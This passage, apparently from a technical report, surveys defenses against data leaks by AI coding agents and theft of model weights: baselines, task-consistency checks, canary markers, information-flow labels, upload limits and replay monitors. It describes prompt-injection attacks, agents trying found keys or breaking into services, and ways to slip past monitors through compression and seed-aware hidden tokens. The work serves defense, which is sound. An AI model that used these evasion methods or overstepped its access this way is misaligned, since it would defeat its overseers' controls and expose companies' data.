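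The baselines failed largely because new behavior was so common. The 58 days included millions of cases of an employee using a machine for the first time, and the testers' logins looked much the same. A rule that flags an agent's first push to a repository could fail the same way at a company where agents start new projects all day. The Los Alamos test was unusually hard because it used only one kind of log, so the fusion methods had little to combine. An agent's new destination would be more suspicious if another log showed that the agent had just read a file unrelated to its task.

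Moving from simulated to real data also causes practical problems. In *Validating an insider threat detection system*, Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues tried their detector at a multinational company with 16,000 employees and one known insider. Their largest simulation had produced 20,000 log entries a day, but the company's file-access logs alone contained more than 750,000 a day. The researchers had to discard most of these entries. They also had to replace some of the detector's features because the real logs contained different information. Some logs did not include a username.

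Researchers have tried to make test data more realistic. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues inserted fictional thefts into the records of real users. A newer system, Chimera, uses language-model agents to play both honest and malicious employees, according to Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat defenses* (2025). Neither provides a record of real coding agents at work, which a defender would need to test a baseline for such agents.

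### Why agents are harder to baseline, and what helps

An agent's behavior can change much faster than an employee's. If a model update makes Acme's agent split its work into smaller pieces, its average might jump from 40 pushes a day to 120. A normal day would then have a z-score of 3.2 against the old baseline. The defender would have to train a new baseline, which could include a leak already in progress and treat it as normal.

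New skills can have the same effect without any change to the model. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes how a user's single approval can give a skill lasting permission to read files, download code and open network connections. A sudden increase in uploads by one agent would look suspicious, but comparing agents with their peers wouldn't reveal the increase if many adopted the skill together, as they did with the screenshot workaround.

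An agent's behavior also changes with its tasks. A developer may ask it to fix a web page in the morning and reorganize a database in the afternoon, and each task involves different files and tools.

When an agent uses its developer's login, the baseline combines the behavior of both. Most of the leaked screenshots went to a personal account. If the developer often pushes hobby projects to that account, it would already be a familiar destination in the shared baseline. If the agent had its own identity, its first push there would be new.

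Agents also give defenders some advantages. A company can replay last month's tasks through a new model in a sandbox to measure its normal behavior before deploying it, which it can't do with a new employee. Many agents record each command and the request that led to it, although a company should keep its own copy, since Mitiga's test skill left the audit log empty. The request is especially useful because it describes what the agent was supposed to do, which an employee's logs rarely show.

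*Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines how to detect AI systems that escape human control. Experts interviewed for the study thought that looking for departures from normal behavior was the most practical way to find unfamiliar threats, though one cautioned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend in. According to the study, hand-written descriptions of known threats have historically worked better than automated searches for anything unusual.

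### Was it the agent or the developer?

A defender can use a separate baseline for an agent only if the logs show which actions were the agent's. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied the closely related problem of finding agents that employees run without their company's approval. They tested detectors on one Windows laptop in November 2026, using 12 simulated agents and nine harmless workloads, and ran each test five times. Most of the agents kept a connection open to a real AI service and regularly ran harmless commands.

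Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioral twins" of the agents. They ran the same scripts, with the same commands and timing, but contacted an ordinary service such as a package registry. A detector that uses only behavior can't distinguish an agent from its twin, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin.

Canale and Soulis tested two simple behavioral rules. The first flagged any script-running program, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. It found nine of the 12 agents but also flagged four of the nine harmless workloads, including all three twins and a normal package installation. The second rule, which covered every kind of program, found ten agents and also flagged four harmless workloads. It also flagged a code editor and part of Windows among the laptop's everyday software.

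Agent Detector checks whether a program is talking to a known AI service and combines this with the program's behavior. In its developers' tests, it detected all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the nine harmless workloads. When they ran it with administrator rights, it detected 11. These results are promising but imprecise, because zero false alarms in only nine workloads is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 34%. The developers had also corrected the tool after seeing it fail on some of the same tests.

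Timing was a bigger problem. Agent Detector takes a snapshot, once an hour in normal use. When scans were run at random moments, 15 of 40 caught an agent that connected only intermittently. For AI services that share internet addresses with other websites, it could identify the connection only while Windows kept the DNS lookup in its cache, for at most five minutes. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux environment on the laptop, and one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary.

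A snapshot that finds an agent running at 2 p.m. can't show whether that agent pushed code at 2:20. For that, a defender needs a continuous record of which program started which. If the agent started a shell and the shell started git push, the push was probably the agent's. Canale and Soulis saw this kind of link by accident when Agent Detector correctly attributed one of their test programs to the AI coding agent running their experiment. To prevent such attribution, they started the test programs through a small launcher that immediately closed, which broke the visible link. A log of every new process, which Sysmon can provide on Windows, could still preserve the link.

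A separate login for the agent is simpler and more reliable. It also works at the hosting service, which can't monitor the processes on a developer's laptop. The company still has to keep the developer's credentials away from the agent, or the agent may use them when its own login fails.

### Comparing an agent with its task

Doron Shavit (2026) of the identity-security company Silverfort, in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, tested two baselines designed for agents. Shavit combined logged runs of an office assistant into sessions for 12 imaginary users, each with a different mix of tasks. Both baselines measured how often the agent used each tool, how much its inputs varied and how its actions were timed, and scored the results with the Mahalanobis distance. One learned from the current session and the other from the user's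 earlier sessions.

Shavit compared these baselines with a check of the agent's actions against its task. Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the tools the agent should need and, where the request makes them clear, details such as the recipient. Ordinary code then checks each action against the plan. In one example, a user asked who was attending an event, and the event's description contained hidden instructions to email an attacker. The check blocked the email because sending email was not in the plan.

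Shavit set every detector to flag 5% of harmless actions, so one that flagged actions at random would catch 5% of the harmful ones:

| Detector | Another person takes over the session | The user's tasks gradually change | Planted instructions hijack the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from the current session | 12% | 15% | 11% |
| Baseline from earlier sessions | 24% | 13% | 7% |
| Check against the task | 5% | 5% | 76% |

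The check against the task caught most of the hijacked actions, while the baselines did little better than chance. A hijacked agent may use a familiar tool at a normal time, so only a comparison with the user's request shows that it had no reason to. But if an intruder takes over the session and asks for the data directly, the agent's actions match the request and the check has no mismatch to detect. The baselines did somewhat better in that case, but even the best one missed three quarters of the intruder's actions. The baseline from the current session also needed 20 actions before it could score any.

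Checking against the task raises many false alarms. In a separate test on 76 tasks, the strictest version reduced successful attacks from 46% to 3% but flagged something in 40% of harmless tasks. A more lenient version, which let the agent look up the user's own data freely, flagged 25% of harmless tasks and blocked 9%, while 4% of attacks still reached their harmful step. This version still had to check web page fetches, because an agent can put stolen data in the address it requests.

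These figures come from replaying the logs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The newer GPT-5.2 ignored the planted instructions in all 20 runs when Shavit tried the same kind of attack on it, so the check had nothing to stop. The test also didn't cover mistakes or agents that overstep, which caused many of the known leaks.

For a coding agent, the check would have to cover more than the choice of tool. A plan for fixing a bug at Acme has to include git push, so a list of permitted tools would allow a push to either Acme's repository or the outsider's. The plan would also need to name the repository, but in Shavit's test 61% of the steps left such details open because the request did not determine them. Acme could fill in the repository from the agent's session settings, much as Anthropic's git proxy does with the branch. A plan would be harder to write for the developers who asked for before-and-after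 screenshots in a pull request, because their request required an upload to somewhere reviewers could see but did not say where.

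## Do planted markers and data-flow tracking catch what the other methods miss?

Checking an agent's actions against its task fails when the task doesn't determine where the data should go. A defender can plant something no task needs, such as a fake key, or track private data from where the agent reads it to where it tries to send it. Planted markers almost never match by accident, but they work best against large thefts and often reveal them late. Data-flow tracking can stop a leak even after the agent has summarized or translated the data, though strict versions also block a lot of ordinary work.

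### Fake keys

Acme could put a fake key in a settings file in its billing project and have the service that issued it report every attempt to log in with it. Any attempt would be worth investigating.

The alarm usually comes after the leak. If Acme's agent pushes the project to an outsider's repository on Monday and the outsider tries the planted key on Friday, Acme finds out four days late, though still much sooner than the screenshot leak was discovered. An outsider who only wants the code may never try the key.

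Git makes an earlier alarm possible. If the fake key is in an old file that nobody edits, Acme's routine pushes won't include it, but a first push to an outsider's empty repository will. A program on the agent's machine could check what git is about to send and stop any push that contains the key. It would also stop a team that was legitimately moving the project to a new repository, and it would miss an agent that leaked a few files that didn't contain the key.

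An agent can also set off the alarm without trying to exfiltrate anything. If its own login fails, it may try every key it can find. OpenAI has reported that its models searched GitHub for leaked keys during training. The source of the login attempt helps distinguish this behavior from exfiltration. An attempt from the agent's own machine suggests the agent overstepped, while one from an unfamiliar address suggests the key has left the company.

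### Marked documents

Some marked documents contact the defender's server when someone opens them. This fails if the reader is offline, or if a service keeps only the document's text, as AI services typically do. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes markers hidden in the text itself. A filter run by the AI company, or by a proxy in front of its service, looks for the marker before the text reaches the model.

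Each file gets its own 16-byte code, calculated from the file's identifier and a secret key. To mark an existing document, the system hides the code in three ways: it replaces ordinary spaces with lookalikes, inserts invisible characters, and swaps some Latin letters for Cyrillic ones that look the same. It can also generate a fake document with a small language model, hiding the code in the model's choice of words as well as in invisible characters and swapped letters. The filter needs to recover only one copy of the code to identify the file.

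Raz and colleagues tested both kinds on 100 documents each:

| What happened to the text | Code recovered from marked existing documents | Code recovered from generated documents |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, pasting and rewrapping lines | 100% | 99% |
| Routine clean-up of spaces and special characters | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate removal of hidden characters | 0% | 97% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0% | 0% |

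The last row matters most for agents, which often summarize what they read. The existing documents were also English prose from Wikipedia. In source code, a swapped letter or space can stop a program from running, so a defender would probably have to put the marker in comments.

The filter found no codes in 100 unmarked documents, each tested with four decoders under two versions of the scheme, for a total of 800 attempts. The researchers calculate that the chance of a random match with a register of ten million codes is about 3 in 10³². But a correct match shows only that marked text reached the filter, not that anyone was wrong to send it. A coding agent sends the files it reads to its model, so a filter at the model's provider would raise an alarm whenever the agent opened a marked file as part of its job. The method would suit channels where the document should never appear, such as public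 comments or an AI service that the company hasn't approved.

In a test with AI-directed ransomware, Raz and colleagues put two marked documents among 288 files. The ransomware picked ten files that looked valuable and sent their contents to a model for analysis. The proxy recognized a marked document and cut off access to the model before the ransomware encrypted anything. The researchers ran this test once with each kind of document, and the ransomware did not try to alter the text.

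Canaries are much less useful against small leaks. With two marked documents among 288, a leak of one randomly chosen file has a 0.7% chance of including either. A leak would need to contain 85 randomly chosen files for the chance to pass 50%. Tempting file names, such as the researchers' "Crypto_Wallet_Seed_Phrase.txt", make a canary more likely to catch a thief who is looking for valuables, but they don't help catch an agent that pastes the wrong log into a bug report.

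### Following data to its destination

Data-flow tracking, which researchers call information-flow control, protects the real data instead of a decoy. The software that runs the agent labels everything the agent reads and applies the strictest label to the whole session. It checks that label against the destination before it lets the agent send anything.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates this with an agent that can read a private repository and comment on a public one. GitHub's MCP server can label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. If a stranger's issue asks Acme's agent for details of the billing project, the labels change as follows:

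| Step | Label on the new material | Label on the session |
|---|---|---|
| A developer asks the agent to answer the issue | Public, trusted | Public, trusted |
| The agent reads the public issue | Public, untrusted | Public, untrusted |
| The agent reads a file in the private billing repository | Private, trusted | Private, untrusted |
| The agent tries to comment on the public issue | – | Blocked, because anyone can read the comment |

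The session would keep its private label even if the agent translated, summarized or encoded the file, so the check doesn't depend on the words in the comment. Fingerprint matching would fail to recognize the file after most of those changes. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that a hijacked agent can encode secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. Enforced labels would also have stopped the comment in GitLost, if every tool the agent used had supplied the right labels.

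A label can also list the people allowed to read the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines such lists by keeping only the names that appear on all of them. If Ana and Ben can read one file, and Ben and Carla can read another, the agent can send a summary of both only to Ben. GitHub's tenant restriction allows an agent to copy payroll code to an internal repository that every employee can read. Such lists could stop this.

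How well labels prevent mistakes depends on the rule that uses them. In Microsoft's GitHub example, the rule blocks a public comment only when the session is both private and untrusted. Its sample rule for messages in Teams, a workplace chat service, allows any message from a trusted session. Costa and colleagues reason that when an agent has read nothing untrusted, a release of private data is probably intentional. The screenshot leak in Glow's Minesweeper test is a counterexample. The agent put private images in a public repository, although nothing in Glow's account suggests that it had read an outsider's text. To catch such a leak, the rule would have to check private data against its destination in every session, trusted or not.

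A company sometimes wants to publish private material, so a strict rule needs exceptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) favors asking a person to approve each release, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. Its method also tells the agent about the labels and rules in advance so that it can plan around them. An agent might then finish its public comment before opening a private file.

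Microsoft and GitHub have built parts of this for coding agents. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, has an experimental setting that enforces labels, but only for selected tools in GitHub's MCP server. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a similar system in Agentic Workflows, the service that Noma attacked in GitLost. The system filtered out untrusted material before the agent saw it. It also tracked private data but did not yet stop the agent from leaking it.

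### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted instructions. An ordinary agent without any checks carried out the attacker's goal 152 times. When the researchers enforced rules based on labels, the number fell to zero.

That result is partly due to how the researchers labeled the data. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing where the next attack will come from. The attacks also had many goals besides stealing data, and none of the tasks involved git. The zero is good evidence that the rules hold when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how many leaks a company would stop.

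The checks also prevented the ordinary agent from finishing many harmless tasks. FIDES lets the agent finish some of them by keeping restricted data out of its view. It stores the data under a name, such as "email 1", and the agent can pass that name to a tool without reading the contents. If the agent needs information about the data, it can query a separate model that has no tools. The session's label stays unchanged unless the agent opens the data.

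| Tasks, with no attack under way | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

These figures are for GPT-4o, which sometimes confused the stored names. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do better. But some failures don't depend on the model's ability. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted. Developers make similar requests when they ask coding agents to fix a bug that a stranger reported.

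*Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) tested a system called CompGuard on tasks closer to a developer's work. In one attack, a tool with no network access reads a settings file and writes a report to a temporary file. A second tool, which has no permission to read passwords, then posts the report to a webhook. Neither step looks wrong by itself, but CompGuard tracks the passwords through the temporary file. Agents without protection completed between 72.9% and 84.5% of the attacks, depending on the model. With CompGuard, no more than 0.8% of attacks succeeded, and agents still solved 98.0% of harmless developer tasks.

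CompGuard wrongly interfered with 10.0% of harmless tasks when it labelled whole files as confidential, but with only 2.0% when it labelled each value separately. A settings file often contains a password next to harmless values such as a port number, and labelling the whole file marks those values as confidential too. CompGuard identifies secrets by looking for names such as PASSWORD or TOKEN and for strings with an entropy of at least 3.8 bits per character, so it shares some weaknesses of content inspection. The harmless commit name in the earlier entropy example scored 3.91, so CompGuard would treat it as a secret if it appeared in a settings file. It might also fail to label a password that is an ordinary word stored under an unusual name.

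### When strict labels spread

A language model mixes everything in its context, so it's hard to track which file influenced which sentence. The cautious choice is to assume that everything the agent has read affects everything it does next, which leads to what researchers call label creep. If an agent opens a private file in step 3 of 20, that step and every later one are labeled private, even if the agent never uses the file again.

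*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) measured the effect on 400 test scenarios. In 140 of them, the labelled data did not influence what the agent sent. FIDES flagged 94 of these harmless cases, while NeuroTaint, the system the paper introduces, flagged one. NeuroTaint also found 37 of the 40 flows in which data influenced the agent's decisions without appearing in its output, while FIDES found 17. But NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 harmless cases in which several sources covered similar topics. Source files from one project often overlap in this way, so NeuroTaint could raise false alarms more often in coding work.

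A tracker that removes labels too readily can miss a leak. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected each action and keeps only their labels. On AgentDojo, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% of test sessions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps the cautious labels but uses them to decide which private records a second model should compare with the outgoing message, so an agent that has read a private file can still send an unrelated message. The second model looks for paraphrases and coded references, but it could make errors of judgment that a simple comparison of labels avoids.

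Dividing the work among several agents also helps, since one agent can read private files while another handles public comments. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks in which agents passed labelled data to each other. Labels spread less when there were more agents, when agents could communicate directly, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. But a defender has to monitor every direct link, and connecting every pair takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20. No arrangement prevented the spread entirely, so the researchers conclude that companies also need safe ways to remove labels. Their simulation used no language models, and they have not yet tested the pattern on real agents.

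*Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which describes a way to confine coding agents, points to the blunter alternative of never giving one environment both sensitive data and a way to send it out. That would make tracking unnecessary, but a coding agent that works on private code usually has to push that code somewhere.

### The agent as a witness

An agent sometimes notices planted instructions and warns its user. The warning requires nothing from the defender and may identify the file that contains the instructions. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents gave such warnings and, separately, how often data left the machine.

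The researchers planted a command in a test or configuration file in each of 20 real software projects. If the command ran, it sent a system file to a server they controlled. They then gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary tasks in these projects over 1,920 runs, and the server recorded whether the data arrived. A second model read the transcripts to decide whether the agent had flagged the planted content, warned the user or refused to run the command. People who checked 192 of the transcripts counted the same number of warnings as the model did, although they disagreed with it on six transcripts.

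| Task | Data left | Agent gave a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |

When the agent was running tests, at least 79% of the leaks happened without a warning from it, even if every warning it gave came in a run that leaked data. The agent had often read the planted file. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it treats configuration files as something to examine during installation, but test files as something to run.

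Adding security rules to the agent's instructions raised the share of runs in which the agent gave a warning from 10.1% to 14.8%. The share of runs in which data left fell only from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers say the warning often comes too late to stop the command. A company could pause the agent's network access as soon as it gives a warning, but that would help only when the warning comes before the command runs.

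The software around the model also affects the result. In runs without added skills or rules, data left in 22.6% of cases when GPT-5.4 ran in Codex, but in 7.7% when it ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The figure was 23.0% for the newer GPT-5.5 in Codex and 6.6% for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. A low figure may reflect an agent running fewer commands rather than being more alert. In one example, a very short request led Codex to run two test commands instead of six, and it never reached the planted one. None of the four combinations gave a warning in more than 13% of runs.

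Zhu and colleagues planted a command in every project, so their study can't show how often agents give false warnings. It also covers only planted instructions, and an agent that misunderstands what it may publish, as in the screenshot leak, has no suspicious text to report.

The planted commands would also be hard to catch with a data-flow tracker that labels only what the agent reads. The command itself opened the system file and sent it, so the agent might receive only the test results. Shah and Kathrotia have the operating system restrict which files and network addresses each tool, and any program it starts, can use. Those limits apply whether or not the agent detects what it is running.

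## Are stolen model weights easier to detect?

Because model weights are so large, a company can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves its network. A model with one trillion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours. If the company limited outgoing data to 1 GB a day, copying it would take 1,000 days.

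| What leaves | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At a steady 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GitHub access token | 40 bytes | Instant | Under a hundredth of a second |
| A million lines of code | 40 MB | 3 seconds | 58 minutes |
| A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each | 140 GB | 3 hours | 140 days |
| A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each | 1 TB | 22 hours | 1,000 days |

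A volume limit can therefore delay the theft of a large model by years, but it does almost nothing to protect secrets or source code.

The size of model weights also makes false alarms less disruptive. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed having a language model score how surprising each outgoing message is, since weights written out as text would look like gibberish. A filter for weights can let flagged messages through as long as their total size stays small, whereas a filter for passwords has to stop every match because one password is enough to do harm. At 100 MB of flagged text a day, it would take 20,000 days to send out the 2 TB that Karvonen assumes for GPT-4.

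None of the leaks described earlier involved a laboratory's model weights. The evidence on how well these defenses work comes from calculations and experiments, not from thefts that a company caught.

### Setting and enforcing a limit

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt described a design in which the servers that hold the weights sit in an inner data center and all outgoing data passes through a few cables. Splitters copy the signal to several independent meters, so an attacker would have to tamper with all of them. The cables also have limited bandwidth, which would slow a theft even if every meter failed.

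Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that compressing the model's answers and restricting uploads would cheaply prevent anyone from taking the weights without getting past the building's physical security. He gave a 60% chance that these measures would at least be a useful line of defense.

The limit has to be high enough for the company's legitimate traffic. On servers that only answer customers' questions, that traffic is mostly text. Training and development involve much larger files. A checkpoint, which is a copy of a model saved during training, is at least as large as the weights. Datasets can run to many terabytes, and container images (software packaged with everything it needs to run) are often several gigabytes. A limit of 1 GB a day would stop engineers from moving any of these out, but a limit high enough for one checkpoint would also allow someone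 to steal one model.

A company could exempt transfers to its own storage, but the exemption has to name the company's own account. Exempting the whole storage service would be too broad, just as allowlisting all of GitHub is. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) warn that a developer with valid credentials could send full checkpoints to outside storage, and that a training job might save weights where too many people can read them. An agent with the same credentials could do either by mistake.

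Greenblatt suggests training models in a separate data center with even stricter limits, then physically carrying the finished weights to the servers that handle customer requests.

### What RAND and the laboratories have published

In 2024, the research organization RAND published Nevo, Karpur and colleagues' early study of model weight security. It identified 38 ways to attack the weights and defined five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. A company at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, one at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at level 5 might stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable attackers.

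Anthropic adopted a limit on outgoing data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limit "preliminary" and gives no figure for it. The company expected to lower the limit over time, until an attacker already inside its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. Introducing the limit also forced the company to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to problems.

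Anthropic also began requiring a second person to approve each request for access to the weights. The employee has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. An agent that had only an employee's password could not complete these steps alone, but one already running in the employee's session when the request was approved might be able to use the access.

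These safeguards target criminal groups, corporate spies and what Anthropic calls basic insiders. They do not aim to stop "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A coding agent that works on those systems would fit that definition if it counts as an insider. The 2025 safeguards may therefore not have been designed to stop the agents most able to leak weights.

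Anthropic described the safeguards as a first version that it would keep improving. OpenAI locked down its model weights after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Why the limit is weaker than it looks

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief can compress a model much further than a company that needs to run it efficiently, because the thief can repair the damage afterwards with more training. They reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which is about a 14-fold reduction, although the paper gives it as 16-fold. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training, and the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 1.6%.

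At 1.15 bits per weight, the trillion-parameter model would shrink from 1 TB to 144 GB, and a limit of 1 GB a day would delay its theft by 144 days instead of 1,000. Nobody has shown that a model of that size would still work after such compression, although larger models seemed easier to compress. Brown and colleagues suggest that 0.1 bits per weight might be possible for a 70-billion-parameter model. They base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals rather than on tests of a repaired model.

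A faster theft also gives the defender less time to notice it. In Brown and colleagues' model, a thief who needs T days escapes detection with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance that the defender notices on any one day. If p is 1%, a theft that takes 1,000 days has a 0.004% chance of success, while one that takes 144 days has a 24% chance.

Brown and colleagues also tested a watermark hidden in the weights, which would help the owner identify a stolen copy. They found that the watermark requires few resources and is reasonably hard to remove, but it helps only after the theft.

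Some valuable weights are small. A company can adapt a public model to its own work by training an add-on called a LoRA, which often takes up only 10 to 200 MB. Since anyone can download the public model, a thief needs only the add-on. Rinberg estimates in *Text compression can help secure model weights* that a team sends out around 0.7 GB a day, based on about 20 colleagues' use of AI tools. A limit at that level would delay the theft of an add-on by 20 minutes to 7 hours.

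Watching individual customers doesn't solve the problem either, because a thief can spread the data over many accounts so that each receives an ordinary amount. A limit on the data center's total output applies however many accounts the thief has, but it has to be high enough to serve every real customer.

Rinberg roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a limit set to match the traffic would delay a theft by only about a day. A reader objected that the thief would have to replace every customer's answer for 24 hours, which people would notice, and Rinberg agreed. The spare capacity under the limit matters more. If customers use 1 TB a day and the company sets the limit at 1.2 TB to cope with busy periods, a thief could take 0.2 TB a day without displacing any customer's answers, and would need five days to take the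 whole model.

The defender can use compression too, because text compresses much better than weights. In Greenblatt's proposed design, the inner data center compresses each answer and a server outside restores it. Rinberg reports that a language model adapted to the topic can compress chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size, which would allow a limit ten times tighter. Asking the model to shorten its answers before compression reduced math and coding answers to about 3% of their original size, but changed the wording.

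In a more extreme method, a small model on the outside attempts the problem, then receives only the large model's answers to ten yes-or-no questions. This closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production.

### Checking a model's answers by replaying them

Even a tight limit on outgoing data must let the model's answers through, and a thief who controls the server can hide data in them by changing some of the words. Rinberg and colleagues, who include Keri Warr of Anthropic, look for those changes. A model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the model, the question and the seed can calculate which token should come next.

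The company therefore records every question, answer and seed, and replays a random sample on a separate, trusted server. That server can check all of an answer's tokens in one pass, which is several times more efficient than generating them one by one. The sample can be small. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, checking 460 of them gives a 99% chance of including at least one.

The replay doesn't always match, even when nobody has tampered with the server. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model outputs. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 2% of tokens were uncertain in this way.

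A thief can hide data without being caught only in the choice among tokens the checker would accept. If the checker would accept any of n tokens at some position, this choice can carry at most log₂ n bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the thief can send at most 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with about 16 bits for a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

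That is a simplified case. The researchers measured the limit on answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and found that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the channel. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through a service that sends out 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The limit applies to any way of hiding data in the words, so the defender doesn't have to guess which one the thief will use.

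The method also works only if the thief cannot alter the logs, control the seeds, predict which answers the company will check, or tamper with the checking server. It doesn't stop distillation, in which someone trains a copy on the model's ordinary answers, and it doesn't cover an agent that uploads the weights as a file.

The false-positive rate is unclear. The paper's summary gives it as below 10⁻² (1%), but its introduction gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. If the errors are independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain at least one false alarm 5% of the time at the lower rate and 99% of the time at the higher one.

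### Combining evidence from many answers

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token the earlier method classes as dangerous. At least 98% of sequences of 250 honest answers set off a false alarm. The rule also missed every theft by an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker used only words the model already ranked highly. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed this rule, as they had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens.

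The newer monitor keeps a running score instead. Rounding mostly affects tokens that are nearly tied, so a mismatch is more suspicious when the expected token was clearly ahead. Suppose 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch in which the expected token led by at least a certain margin. At the largest step the method allows, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. For honest answers the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. Four answers in a row with such a mismatch would raise the score from its starting value of 1 to about 915.

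A score with this property has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 200 and allow another 0.5% for errors in estimating how often honest answers mismatch, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different gap. The guarantee holds only while the questions, model and hardware resemble those the company used to set up the monitor, when it knew the server was clean.

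The monitor raised no false alarms in the tests. It caught every theft by an attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who did know the seed could change only tokens that were almost tied, and was much harder to catch. The table shows how often the monitor detected that attacker within 250 answers, with the amount of hidden data in brackets:

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
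|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007 bits per token) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The last two models mismatched on about 1.7% of tokens even in honest answers, roughly three to four times as often as the first two, which made the attacker harder to detect. All four are far smaller than a leading laboratory's best model, so a company would have to measure the rate on its own model.

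The attacker's partner also needed the probabilities that some services return with each token. Anthropic's interface doesn't provide them. Withholding them would block this attack, though a slower one might still work.

Weights would leak very slowly even if no one detected the leak. At 0.030 bits per token, 1 TB would take roughly 260 trillion tokens. If each token is about four bytes of text, a service that sends out 1 TB a day would need nearly three years to send that many. A 40-character access token is only 320 bits, so it would fit in about 21 answers of 500 tokens. The know-how behind a model is also compact, and RAND warns in a later report that it can leak through conversations or visible screens.

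Stealing a small secret can sometimes expose the weights too. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of a model from a separate backup service. The bandwidth limit around the main servers doesn't apply to that copy, so the attacker only has to get the decryption key past the limit.

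## How many false alarms do these methods raise?

Leaks are rare compared with ordinary pushes, so a detector that flags only 1% of harmless pushes can still raise more than a hundred false alarms for every leak it catches. A company can use the number of pushes, the base rate of leaks, and the detector's recall and false-positive rate to estimate how many alarms it will get.

### From error rates to alarms

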